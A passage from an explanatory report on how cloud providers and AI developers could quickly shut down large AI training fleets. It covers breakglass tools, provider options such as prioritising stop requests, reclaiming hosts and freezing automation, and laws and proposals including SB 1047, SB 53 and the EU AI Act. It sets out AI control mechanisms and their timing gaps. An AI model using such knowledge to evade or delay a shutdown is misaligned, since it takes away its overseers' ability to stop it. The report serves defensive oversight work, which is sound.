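Emergency tools also need regular testing, and engineers need practice using them. Google has found that important automation that rarely runs tends to be fragile, because the systems around it change and nobody notices that it no longer works. People also lose their skills when software does the work for them. In another outage, a bad configuration made programs across Google crash repeatedly. The backup access tools worked, but Google found that its engineers needed to know them better and test them more often.

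Rehearsals carry some risk. Google's engineers once blocked access to one database out of about a hundred as a test. Within minutes, employees and outside users could not reach important systems. The engineers tried to undo the change but failed because they had never tested the rollback procedure. They took up to an hour to restore access by another method. Google now requires thorough tests of rollback procedures before any exercise of that size.

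The teams that run the breakglass tools test them regularly on a small scale and build them from the same code as everyday tools where possible, so that daily use reveals many of the bugs. But small tests cannot reveal every problem. Google's installation system, for example, worked until thousands of machines needed it at once. A full-scale rehearsal would probably be least disruptive before the fleet's first training run or between two runs, when there is no work to lose.

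### What only the provider can do

Before an emergency, a customer can prepare its scripts, divide its fleet among accounts and ask for higher limits. The provider has further options once an emergency has begun. For each option, the table separates what public sources confirm from what is inferred.

| Provider's option | Confirmed | Inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise API limits at once | AWS engineers tightened and later relaxed request limits during the October 2025 outage | They could raise one customer's limits above the normal level within minutes |
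| Give stop requests priority | AWS put urgent requests to Lambda, its service for running short programs, ahead of less urgent ones in the same outage | EC2 could put terminations ahead of launches and other work |
| Reclaim hosts as with Spot machines | AWS, Microsoft and Google reclaim machines from customers who have agreed to it | They could reclaim a full-price fleet of 12,500 instances the same way |
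| Command the hosts directly | A Joyent operator rebooted a whole data center with one command, and early Google engineers could reboot all their search machines together | A large provider could do this today to one customer's AI fleet |

None of the four is confirmed as a way to stop a large AI fleet. In each case, the provider has done something similar for another purpose or on other machines.

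Raising the limits is probably the simplest option, but the customer still has to send the requests and the control plane has to process them.

Priority helps when the control plane has a backlog. In a hypothetical case where 30,000 operations are waiting and the control plane handles 50 per second, a stop order at the back of the queue would wait ten minutes before the first instance went down. With priority, it would not wait. The Lambda case is one example of the use of priority. Another is Google's recovery from the disk-erasing accident, when its engineers moved the network traffic for reinstalling machines ahead of some other traffic.

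The provider can reclaim hosts or command them directly without using the public API, so these are the only options that work if the customer cannot or will not cooperate. The provider must also decide who may give the order. Early on, Google engineers could log in to many machines at once with broad powers. For security reasons, Google later replaced these logins with programs on its machines that accept only approved kinds of command and record who sent each one. At a provider with similar controls, someone with permission for an emergency stop has to be reachable at night.

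A provider can also freeze its own automation, as Google's engineers did in both the disk-erasing accident and the outage of June 2019. In an emergency stop, a freeze would keep repair software from treating thousands of unresponsive hosts as broken and restarting them. The provider should first check that the stop itself does not need the same automation.

### What laws and proposals require

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a model that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. The shutdown would have had to cover the training and the copies of the model under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for the resources of any customer who rented enough to train such a model.

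The bill did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours. A developer that needs 20 minutes to terminate 25,000 instances under EC2's default limits might have complied, and so might one that needs several hours. The bill also told developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which would sometimes be a reason to go more slowly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

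SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It does not require a shutdown capability, and a developer could meet either deadline with the machines still running.

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of systems it classifies as high-risk to let a person interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. The Act sets no maximum time for this. The requirement applies to a single AI system in use, such as one that screens job applicants, not to a rented fleet of servers.

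Research on halting AI is mostly about governments stopping many companies at once. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, published *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis. The paper sets out the technical means governments would need for a coordinated halt, such as tracking AI chips and monitoring how data centers use them. A government with those means would know where to send a stop order, but the cloud provider would still need a fast way to carry it out.

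In a 2024 RAND paper on controls built into hardware, Kulp and colleagues consider chips that work only with a renewable license. A government or provider could stop a fleet of these chips by refusing renewal, without sending a stop order, even if every management system had failed. The delay would depend on how much the current license still allows. If licenses lasted a day, some chips could keep computing for almost that long, so the method would work better as a backup than as a first response.

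After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes of certain problems, according to CyberScoop. This target does not cover stopping the machines. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs does 50,000 GPU-hours of work in 30 minutes, and EC2 would need less than 10 minutes to accept termination requests for the whole fleet.
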